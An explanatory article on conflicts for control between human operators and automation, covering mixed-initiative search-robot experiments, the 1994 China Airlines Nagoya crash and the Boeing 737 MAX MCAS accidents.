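The robot in Toulouse took control once, in response to a low battery. In some other search robots, software monitors the driving throughout the mission and can change who drives whenever progress is poor. Researchers call this mixed-initiative control because either the operator or the software can start a transfer. The simpler alternative is human-initiated switching, where only the operator decides when the robot drives itself.

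Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested both arrangements. The operator can either drive their robot remotely with a joypad or click a point on the map and let the robot navigate there by itself. Rescue workers often have to do something else while driving, such as reporting what they have found, so software that detects a neglected robot and gets it moving again could be useful.

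### What the software measures

A planning program continuously calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if the map were complete and the sensors perfect. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed s_R from this ideal speed s_E and smooths the result, so that a brief slowdown has little effect:

e_t = s_E − s_R

E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1)

In the first version, the software switched control between the operator and the robot when the smoothed error E exceeded 0.07 metres per second. Chiou and colleagues replayed recordings of operators who had chosen for themselves when to switch, and picked the threshold and smoothing factor that best reproduced the timing of those switches. The raw error can't exceed 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot stops dead, E takes 20 updates to pass the threshold.

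The error indicates poor progress, but not its cause or whether the other driver would do better. The software just switches to the other setting. This works only if the other driver can fix the problem and both accept the transfer.

The first version switched control far too often in a pilot test. Its replacement uses fuzzy logic, which lets an error count as partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches control only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight space. Under the published definitions, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at an error of about 0.074 metres per second. That is close to the old threshold, so the exception for reversing may matter more than the fuzzy logic.

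### Faster in simulation but not in a real building

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial sensor noise disrupted the autonomous navigation. In another, the operators had to judge whether pairs of rotated 3D objects were identical, which distracted them from driving.

Twelve people then drove a real robot through part of a university building. They looked for hazard signs and for stuffed toys that represented victims, and sketched their findings on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser sensor.

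| Average per run | Simulation, human-initiated | Simulation, mixed-initiative | Real robot, human-initiated | Real robot, mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Switches in total | 10.4 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Switches by the software | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

In the simulation, mixed-initiative control was significantly faster than human-initiated control, by 44 seconds, and operators found it easier. But the same people had done the human-initiated runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The software made only 1.3 switches per run, and none for four of the 16 participants, so those switches alone are unlikely to explain the time saved. Having the software there may also have let operators concentrate on the 3D objects. One participant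 said that if he neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

The real-robot experiment is the fairer comparison because the order of the conditions varied between participants. Mixed-initiative control was about 22 seconds slower than human-initiated switching, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only human-initiated switching was significantly faster than remote driving alone, which took 366.3 seconds. With 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction, but it provides no evidence that the software's initiative improved on the operators' judgement.

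### How the struggle for control arises

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to what they call "conflict for control". Suppose the operator has set the centre of an office as the goal, then takes over and drives towards a hazard sign to read it. The robot is no longer moving towards the centre, so the error grows until the software switches to autonomous navigation. The operator hasn't finished reading, so they switch back and the cycle repeats. This is mutual preemption, since either side can take control from the other at any time.

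The operator and the software are pursuing different goals, but only because the software is still following an old instruction from the operator. If it had received the new one, there would have been no conflict. In the Toulouse experiment, by contrast, the operator was usually the one who lacked the crucial information.

After each switch, the software has to wait a couple of seconds before it can switch again. The delay didn't prevent the conflict, because reading a sign or squeezing past a box takes longer.

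The researchers inferred conflicts from participants' comments and the number of switches, rather than counting them directly. Operators made about 11.7 switches per run under mixed-initiative control, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch, as would be expected if they were undoing some of the software's decisions. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer (r = 0.68). The conflicts may have wasted time, or the software may have intervened more often when an operator was already struggling.

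Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) later counted conflicts in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*. They analysed 14 people's runs with a simulated robot, comparing Chiou's software with a new design. Participants were told that neither they nor the software had the final say. The experimenter recorded a conflict whenever the software switched control and the operator reversed it within two seconds, and participants were also supposed to say "conflict" when they disagreed.

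With Chiou's software, the experimenter counted 6.4 conflicts per run, or about one every 27 seconds. Each conflict consists of two switches, one by the software and one by the operator. Conflicts would therefore account for almost 13 of the 13.7 switches in an average run, so the operator would have accepted very few of the software's switches.

### Switching before performance drops

The new design tries to choose between remote driving and autonomous navigation before the robot gets into difficulty. It divides the planned route into areas, looks up how well the robot is likely to function in each one under either mode, and picks the better option.

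| Average per run | Chiou's software | Predictive software |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 170.9 | 177.8 |
| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on the secondary task (seconds) | 7.9 | 10.4 |

Both conflict counts fell significantly, but the runs were no faster. Operators also took longer to respond to the secondary task, probably because they spent more time driving. The experiment had no human-initiated condition, so it can't show whether either program was better than leaving the switching to the operator.

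The comparison also gave the new design an advantage, because Ramesh and colleagues had programmed it with the hazard in each area, while Chiou's software could react only once progress had slowed. A robot that had to recognise rough ground or sensor noise itself would make more mistakes.

Nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive software and four had no preference. The last participant preferred Chiou's software because its "silly mistakes" were easy to spot and correct, whereas the smarter program's mistakes might be harder to detect. This concern is reasonable, and counting conflicts would not reveal undetected mistakes, because an operator who doesn't notice a bad switch won't reverse it.

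### Is the operator available, and where are they going?

Chiou's software can also hand control to an operator who doesn't want it. If sensor noise slows the robot while it is navigating by itself, the software switches to remote driving even if the operator is busy, which may leave the robot with no driver.

Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, used a webcam to estimate which way the operator was facing. If the operator was looking away from the control screen, the robot stayed in autonomous navigation or switched to it. In a test with eight people, switches fell from 6.4 to 5.5 per run and the workload score from 34.9 to 30.4, but neither difference was significant, and completion time hardly changed. Head direction is a crude measure of attention, since someone can face the screen while thinking about something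 else.

Estimating the operator's availability would not have helped with the hazard sign, because that operator was watching the screen and driving. The software needed information about where the operator was going. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) adds an estimate of the operator's intent to the estimate of availability. In a simulated test, the combined system had fewer conflicts and collisions than Chiou's software. This remedy most closely matches the cause Chiou and colleagues identified, but the test does not separate the effect of estimating intent from that of estimating availability.

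### Explaining the intervention

Chiou's software announced its switches with an alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen, but didn't give a reason. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested whether giving reasons helps. Their participants steered a character across a frozen lake in a computer game. The player and the software each had incomplete and sometimes wrong information about which squares were slippery. When the software judged a move unsafe or too long, it either blocked the move or made a different one, with or without an explanation, but it gave way if the player insisted.

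Across the 29 players analysed, teams scored highest when the software replaced the player's move, but most players' least favourite version was the one that did this without an explanation. Most preferred the version that blocked the move and explained why. Explanations did not significantly improve the score, whether the software replaced moves or blocked them. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too simple for explanations to matter. This is plausible, but the benefit of explanations for performance remains unproven.

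Operators also differ in how much information they want. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) tested a bar showing the robot's condition at three levels of detail. Operators disagreed about which level was best, and the middle one got the lowest ratings overall. The experiment found no significant difference in how much of the time they drove manually.

Natarajan and colleagues then adapted the interventions to each player. Their software estimated how likely the player was to comply, updated the estimate after every response, and used it to plan interventions. In an analysis of 25 new players, it scored higher than the fixed rules, and 68% of the players preferred it.

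Software that learns that a user usually complies could intervene more than the user would like. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), which considers using transfer-of-control rules in modern AI agents, argues that agents with greater autonomy should still respect the limits a user has chosen.

### Negotiating for up to four seconds

In *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) replaced the immediate switch with a short negotiation. The screen shows the setting each side proposes, and a bar shows the time left to agree. Either side can accept the other's proposal at any point. Mercier and colleagues' authority controller instead settles conflicts using priorities set in advance.

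The software values the current setting at 1 − g, where g is the error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the alternative at a fixed 0.8. Let Δ be the difference between the two values. The software gives in once

(t/4)^(1/ε) > Δ,

where t is the number of seconds since the negotiation began and ε determines how quickly it becomes willing to concede.

When ε = 1 and the operator drives with an error of 0.5, the software assigns a value of 0.5 to remote driving and 0.8 to autonomous navigation, so it yields control after 1.2 seconds. If the error is 0.9, it takes 2.8 seconds to yield. The difference between the two values can never exceed 0.8, so the software always yields in less than four seconds, whatever the value of ε. The software can contest control, but an operator who refuses to yield always prevails, so the negotiation is less equal than it appears.

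Rothfuß compared this design with Chiou's software in a simulated search. To provoke conflicts, he had operators leave the planned route twice to inspect victims. Operators had fewer collisions when they used the negotiating software, and they found it less intrusive. The comparison of conflicts is harder to interpret because he counted conflicts for Chiou's software but negotiations for the new one. A negotiation is also a disagreement, even if the operator wins it after two seconds, though it is probably less disruptive than having the robot drive off.

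Negotiation can also cover matters other than who has control. *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid* (Schneider, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the path of a machine that helps people with limited mobility stand up.

### Blending the two inputs

Another option is to avoid switching altogether and combine both sides' commands. In the simplest version, the robot carries out

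(1 − a)U + aP,

where U is the operator's command, P is the command the software would give based on its prediction of the operator's goal, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Remote driving corresponds to a = 0 and autonomous navigation to a = 1. Chiou and colleagues discuss intermediate values as a possible extension, but they tested only the two extremes.

Blending would make transfers smoother, but it wouldn't remove the cause of the conflict. If the software has the wrong goal, it will keep pulling the robot away from the hazard sign, only more gently. The blended command can also be worse than either original. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the software steers right, the average sends the robot straight into it. Chiou and colleagues cite Dragan and Srinivasa, who found that blending hurt performance and was unpopular when the software was forceful and wrong.

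### Disagreeing with a tool or with a teammate

These remedies treat the dispute as a technical problem. *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the nature of a conflict also depends on how the operator thinks of the robot. An operator who sees it as an advanced tool will disagree with it about how to carry out the task, and will compromise if they trust its performance. If they see it as a teammate with its own beliefs and intentions, they will see the same disagreement as personal, and resolving it will depend on trust in the relationship.

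The theory comes with two methods for studying such conflicts, both from a project in which people and robots assess threats. For technical disagreements, researchers can use the Brunswik lens model, which represents a judgement as a weighted combination of cues. If the person and the robot notice the same two warning signs but reach different conclusions, comparing the weights each gave to those signs shows where they differ. For disagreements between teammates, the researchers use immersive simulations and natural dialogue to bring out the different stories each side tells about the situation.

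Most comments from the search-robot experiments fit the tool model. Participants talked about whether the software was reliable and whether it made the same switches they would have. The theory would predict that better switching decisions would help these operators more than friendlier announcements. Neither Chiou nor Ramesh measured how participants thought of the robot, so their experiments can't test that prediction.

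## Nagoya, 1994: pilots push against an autopilot that is trying to climb

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. As was possible on some Airbus airliners, a pilot and the autopilot were both controlling the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) at the same time, through different parts of the tail. The search robots, by contrast, had one driver at a time, so an operator and the software could compete only by switching control back and forth.

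### From an accidental go-around to a stall

The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found that neither technical failure nor weather contributed to the crash. The first officer was flying the approach by hand at night while the captain monitored. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, where the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot moves it in the same direction as when reducing thrust.

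Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its intended path. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not determine which one, but they think the crew may have wanted help returning to the path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began a climb. The captain told the first officer to push the nose down, and he kept pushing.

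| Local time | Event | Nose-up angle of the tailplane |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3° |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | 5.3° |
| 20:14:37 | Tailplane gets close to its nose-up limit | 12.3° |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 12.3° |
| 20:14:57 | An automatic stall protection increases thrust | 12.3° |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | 12.3° |
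| 20:15:11 | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | 12.3° |
| 20:15:26 | Nose points 53° above the horizon | About 8° |
| 20:15:45 | Aircraft hits the ground beside the runway | About 7° |

Two seconds after disconnecting the autopilots, the first officer said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell. The whole sequence took 100 seconds.

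### Why pushing made things worse

An A300 has two ways of changing its pitch. The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back, and the elevators are flaps along its rear edge. When a pilot pushes the control column, the elevators move and the nose goes down. The whole tailplane can also tilt, more slowly. Pilots use this to trim the aircraft, which means setting it to hold its pitch without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. The tailplane, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so one degree of tailplane movement has a much larger effect than one degree of elevator movement.

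The autopilot normally controlled both the elevators and the tailplane. A pilot could override its command to the elevators by pushing with a force of about 20 kilograms, because a torque limiter then disconnected the autopilot's motor from them. But in go-around mode the autopilot stayed engaged however hard the pilot pushed. Because the aircraft wasn't climbing as the mode required, the autopilot kept tilting the tailplane further nose-up.

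At first the two movements roughly cancelled out. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that the first officer's pushing masked the growing imbalance. The aircraft descended for a while because he had also reduced thrust. From about 20:14:30 the tailplane had the stronger effect, and the nose began to rise.

Disconnecting the autopilots stopped the automatic trimming but left the tailplane where it was. Then alpha floor, a protection that applies full thrust when an aircraft gets close to a stall, made the situation worse, because the engines hang below the wings and extra thrust pushes the nose up. The captain reduced the thrust, but soon decided to go around and increased it again while the tailplane was still near its limit. He used the trim switch only in short bursts, probably because he did not know how far out of position the tailplane was.

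Mercier and colleagues would call this a preemption conflict, with two users of one resource, the aircraft's pitch. Pushing the column gave the first officer the right to take the elevators from the autopilot, but not the tailplane. The cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the sound of his trim switch three times while the autopilots were on, and each time the switch did nothing. The accident therefore involved two of the three recurring design faults, because the trim switch had no effect and pushing the column had the side effect of making the autopilot move the tailplane.

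### The captain knew the mode

Unlike the captain in the MD-88 case, the captain at Nagoya noticed the mode change, and told the first officer twice after the autopilots came on that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But neither pilot managed to leave that mode. Pressing the button for landing mode does not cancel a go-around on this aircraft. The pilot first has to select other modes for vertical and sideways guidance. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thinks the crew probably just pressed the landing button.

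It also suggests three reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known the autopilots were on, he may have thought the first officer had cancelled go-around mode, or he may have believed from his experience on the Boeing 747 that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot. The A300 may have encouraged the last belief, since it lets pilots assist the autopilot with small inputs on the column while the autopilot is capturing the approach path.

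The crew had little chance to notice what the tailplane was doing. Its position indicators and trim wheels are on the central pedestal, out of view of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed a sound, the "whooler", to accompany tailplane movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator found that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for a reduction. Airbus then removed the sound completely for flight under autopilot.

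In comments printed with the Japanese report, the French accident investigation bureau disagreed with parts of this analysis. It argued that the unusual force on the column was a clear sign of bad trim, and that every pilot learns to disconnect automation that behaves unexpectedly. It pointed out that the first officer had done an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around during his 1992 training. The Japanese investigators confirmed that his instructor had ticked this item, but could not find out how the exercise went.

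The French advice would have worked if the crew had followed it early enough. But other crews had made the same mistake before, so it is hard to blame the accident on two pilots forgetting their basic training.

### Three earlier incidents

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes three incidents in which a crew pushed against the autopilot and the tailplane moved the other way. All three aircraft recovered.

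| Incident | Why the crew pushed | Highest pitch | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A300-600, March 1985 | They apparently thought the autopilot was off and wanted to keep descending | 24° | 119 knots |
| A300B4, Helsinki, January 1989 | The captain had hit the go levers by accident and wanted to spare passengers a sharp climb | 35.5° | 94 knots |
| A310, Moscow, February 1991 | The controller had ordered a go-around, and the pilot wanted a gentler climb | 88° | 30 knots |

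The Helsinki crew recovered by trimming with the hand wheel. In Moscow the aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, then stalled, dived and climbed again repeatedly, reaching 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a modification that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot applies more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. The modification, approved in 1988, worked in every mode except go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing, below 400 feet. The Nagoya aircraft had the modification from the factory, but its autopilot was in go-around mode, which was also involved in the Helsinki and Moscow incidents.

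In January 1991, Airbus added warnings to the A300-600 pilots' manual. They were confusing because the manual described the override as protection against a misbehaving autopilot but also told pilots not to work against the autopilot. It gave no criterion for when an override was appropriate.

On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin notifying airlines of a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended" rather than "mandatory" and gave the reason as operational benefits and/or passenger comfort. China Airlines received the bulletin in July and judged it not urgent. The airline planned to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair, but none went for repair before the accident in April 1994.

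Given what the bulletin said, this was a fairly ordinary maintenance decision. The Japanese investigators thought the "recommended" label and the lack of technical background had influenced it considerably, and that the French authorities should have required the modification. The French bureau replied that the official investigators of Helsinki and Moscow had found operational causes and had not asked for any change to the autopilot. That explains the delay, but three similar events in six years were a reason to re-examine the design, whatever each investigation had concluded.

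### Disconnection by force

With the 1993 modification, a pilot who pushes or pulls with more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) in go-around mode above 400 feet disconnects the autopilot, including its control of the tailplane. This is less than the 20 kilograms needed to override the elevators by pushing, so the autopilot should disconnect before it and the pilot can work against each other for long. The tailplane at Nagoya reached its extreme position when the aircraft was still well over 400 feet above the ground. The Japanese investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim.

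The new rule resolves the conflict automatically in the human's favour by treating a strong push as a decision to take control. The pilot gains both preemption and a control guarantee, because the autopilot stays off until a pilot engages it again. Under the old override, the autopilot regained control of the elevators as soon as the pilot stopped pushing. The system also does not have to estimate what the pilot knows or which side is right.

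French regulators made the modification compulsory in August 1994, with a 24-month deadline. The US regulator followed in October and allowed 60 days. According to FAA (1995), the US order still covered go-around mode only above a certain altitude.

The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (1994), objected to this gap in a letter to the regulator. Airbus had argued that pilots need only slight inputs below 400 feet and that the forces would not become very high before landing. The agency replied that the tailplane would still have time to reach its limit. It wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, as Boeing and Douglas autopilots did, and it wanted pilots to get an alert whenever the tailplane moved. The French bureau opposed a new alarm, arguing that too many alarms make flying less safe.

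FAA (1998) describes an order from August 1997 that required the autopilot to disconnect under stick force, regardless of mode and altitude. A further order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998), dealt with repeated tests to check that this function still worked on certain aircraft. EASA's *Introduction of autopilot disconnection by stick force* (2004) extended the requirement to older A300s, in all phases of flight, ten years after Nagoya.

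The remedy applies to the autopilot, but other automation can also oppose a pilot's inputs without disconnecting. According to the FAA, the automation on an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around at Tahiti in September 1993 while the pilot wanted to land. He held the thrust levers back by hand, but during the landing one slipped and moved to full forward thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries. Pilots also had to counter the tailplane on the Boeing 737 MAX, where the automatic trim pushed the nose down instead of up.

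### What it costs to let the pilot win

A force sensor can't distinguish a pilot who wants to take over from one who has just gripped the column hard. In its service bulletin for the 1993 software, Airbus listed as one advantage that the software avoided unwanted disconnections when a pilot takes firm hold of the column. This suggests that the earlier version had sometimes disconnected by accident, though the bulletin doesn't give a frequency.

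A lower threshold ends real conflicts sooner but causes more accidental disconnections. An accidental disconnection matters much more in fog just before touchdown, when the crew may be relying on an automatic landing, than in clear weather at cruising altitude, when a pilot has time to notice and re-engage the autopilot.

In the Moscow incident, the autopilot left go-around mode by itself as the aircraft neared the selected altitude, and the pilot's continued push then disconnected it. By then the tailplane was far out of position, leaving the aircraft badly out of trim. The disconnection gave the crew sole control but did not correct the trim, and the crew still believed that the autopilot was flying the aircraft.

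On the A300-600, an autopilot disconnection sets off a red warning light, a flashing message and a sound like a cavalry charge. These warnings should make pilots less likely to miss it. However, in the simulator experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, many pilots were slow to respond even though all of them noticed the disconnection.

Disconnecting the autopilot can also release an imbalance that it has been counteracting. FAA (2006) ordered new computers for certain Airbus aircraft to prevent a sudden change in pitch when the autopilot disconnects with the aircraft out of trim. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B2 and B4 Series Airplanes* (2007) followed a report of an A300 whose nose rose suddenly after its autopilot disengaged in cruise. The 2006 order concerned defects in the automatic trim, and neither case is evidence that pilots often cause such upsets by pushing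 against the autopilot. But both cases show why the autopilot should disconnect early in a conflict, before the tailplane has moved far.

Letting pilots disconnect the autopilot by force does not prevent every upset of this kind. In September 1994, an A310 approaching Paris Orly flew slightly too fast for its flap setting. This triggered a mode change that the crew did not identify, and the thrust increased. The autopilot was already off, but the pilot trimmed the tailplane nose-up while pushing the column forward. The aircraft pitched up to 59° and stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet.

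Despite these costs, the rule fits the Nagoya accident well. When the autopilots came on, it was reasonable either to land or to climb away for another attempt, but dangerous to pursue both at once. A rule that made the autopilot prevail would probably have saved the aircraft too, since an early go-around with the tailplane and elevators working together is a routine manoeuvre. But that rule would leave pilots unable to overcome a malfunctioning autopilot, which was the purpose of the override.

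## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents: repeated nose-down trim against the pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after takeoff within five months of each other. Lion Air 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the pilots were flying by hand while software repeatedly tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. Unlike the Nagoya crew, who had switched on the autopilot that opposed them, the Lion Air crew had not switched on the software, and their manuals did not explain it.

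### What MCAS was for

The software is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too large. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which countered the nose-up tendency by trimming the tailplane nose-down.

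MCAS activated only in manual flight, with the flaps fully retracted, when the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

Boeing first designed MCAS for higher speeds, where it needed to move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. The same movement has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended MCAS to slower flight. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree movement took a little over nine seconds.

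The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it could activate again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still high. A sensor stuck at a high reading would cause only one movement if the pilots never touched the switches, but they reset MCAS each time they trimmed the nose back up, as pilots learn to do.

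Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS from trimming the nose down. On earlier 737s, pulling against nose-down trim tripped a switch that interrupted it. Boeing bypassed this switch for MCAS because the system had to work as the aircraft approached a stall, when the pilot may well be pulling on the column.

### The struggle on Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. On the accident flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the engineer had not recorded the installation test readings. Some photographs he gave them as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

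The false reading caused problems before MCAS activated. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The first officer needed more than three minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and he began reading it ten seconds before the main struggle with MCAS started.

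The 737 measures trim in units of about one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim recorded (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 23:22:33 | Flaps reach the retracted position, and the tailplane moves nose-down for 10 seconds | 3.8 |
| 23:22:41 | Captain calls for flaps again and trims nose-up | 4.7 |
| 23:25:27 | Flaps are up again, and MCAS acts for 2 seconds before the captain trims against it | 6.2 |
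| 23:25:40 to 23:30:47 | MCAS acts 20 more times, and the crew trims nose-up each time | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 23:30:48 | Captain asks the first officer to take over | 5.4 after the first officer trims |
| 23:31:00 | MCAS acts for 8 seconds, and the first officer trims for 1 | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS acts for 3 seconds, and the first officer trims for 1, then 4 | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS acts for 8 seconds, and the first officer trims for 2 | 1.3 |
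| 23:31:43 | MCAS acts for 4 seconds, and the first officer trims for 2 | 0.3 |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS acts again, and the recording ends about a second later | Not given |

MCAS acted 26 times in the roughly six and a half minutes from the second flap retraction to the end of the flight. The crew responded to the first 25 activations with nose-up trim.

Until the handover, the captain roughly offset MCAS's nose-down trim. The times in the report add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and about two minutes of nose-up trim by the crew. The crew needed longer because MCAS moved the trim faster. In its second activation after the flaps came up, MCAS took six seconds to remove about 1.5 units, and the captain took eight seconds to restore 1.6. Reversing a full MCAS movement would have taken more than 12 seconds on the trim switch.

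The first officer never trimmed for more than four seconds at a time. After he confirmed that he had control, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of about 23 seconds, and he trimmed nose-up for a total of about ten. He also pulled on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds (29 to 42 kilograms), but by then the tailplane was too far out of position. The captain, who had been countering MCAS for over five minutes, was talking to the controller about altitudes. When the first officer told him the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered that it was OK.

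### Who could take the trim from whom

Applying Mercier and colleagues' definitions of access, preemption and control guarantee to the recorded events explains why the struggle could go on for so long. This is an interpretation, as none of the investigations analysed the accidents in these terms.

Both the pilots and MCAS could control the electric motor that moves the tailplane. The pilots could take it from MCAS immediately, and MCAS could take it back five seconds after they released the trim switches. This is mutual preemption with no control guarantee for either side. The search robots' operators faced a similar cycle, but most of them could see that the software was switching control. By contrast, the Lion Air pilots had a stall warning, disagreeing instruments and an unexplained pull on the column.

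The captain and MCAS were also unequal in ways that their rights do not capture. The captain had to fly, answer radio calls, diagnose the fault and judge each time how long to hold the trim switch, while MCAS had only one task and could repeat it without tiring. If he released the switch too early, some of the nose-down trim remained when MCAS activated again.

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS | What the pilot can still use |
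|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column | None | Elevators and electric trim |
| Pressing the trim switches | Stops it, but it may act again after 5 seconds | Elevators and electric trim |
| Setting the cutout switches | Stops it until a pilot moves the switches back | Elevators and a hand wheel |
| Extending the flaps | Stops it until the flaps are up again | Elevators and electric trim |

The cutout switches, on the console between the pilots, disconnect the electric motor. Extending the flaps also keeps MCAS inactive, but an airliner cannot fly a normal route with its flaps extended, so the switches were the only lasting way to end the conflict. The crew of Lion Air 610 extended the flaps for about two minutes, then retracted them. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of this, and there is no sign that the crew knew the flaps had kept MCAS inactive.

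### Two crews that used the cutout switches

Another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. After several nose-down movements, the captain set the switches to cutout. When he put them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them.

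The captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light to maintenance but did not mention the trim problem or the cutout switches in the log, so the next crew could not learn from it how this crew had succeeded. The mechanics worked on the reported symptoms, and the aircraft left the next morning with the same sensor.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 lifted off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS then trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement, MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and he reversed the second movement in full. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them.

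At that moment the aircraft was still out of trim, because the captain had never fully undone the first movement. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. They had to keep pulling on the column, and the first officer reported that trimming by hand was not working. The hand wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases, and the engines were still near takeoff thrust.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim movements from the pilots' switches. The trim motor must have been reconnected by then, presumably because the crew needed electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time.

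The cutout switches guaranteed the pilots control of the trim only by disconnecting the electric trim motor from both MCAS and the pilots. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnects both. A switch that disconnected only MCAS would have let the Ethiopian crew take permanent control of the trim and then correct it electrically.

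### Whose failure was it?

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary of their findings in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing was the catalyst for the chain of events, but the accident would not have happened without the other factors. These included the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the alerts. On the design side, the investigators criticised the dependence on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS and a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work on this aircraft.

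During certification, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", based on how it expected pilots to respond. "Major" is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable a system must be, and US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome. If Boeing had classed the activation as "catastrophic", MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

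The NTSB traced the classification to the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow the procedure for a runaway tailplane if the movements continued. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face a stick shaker warning or disagreeing instruments. A US congressional committee later found that even without these distractions, a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic.

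In all three flights, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not accounted for the effect of several alerts at once, and asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider this on other airliners too.

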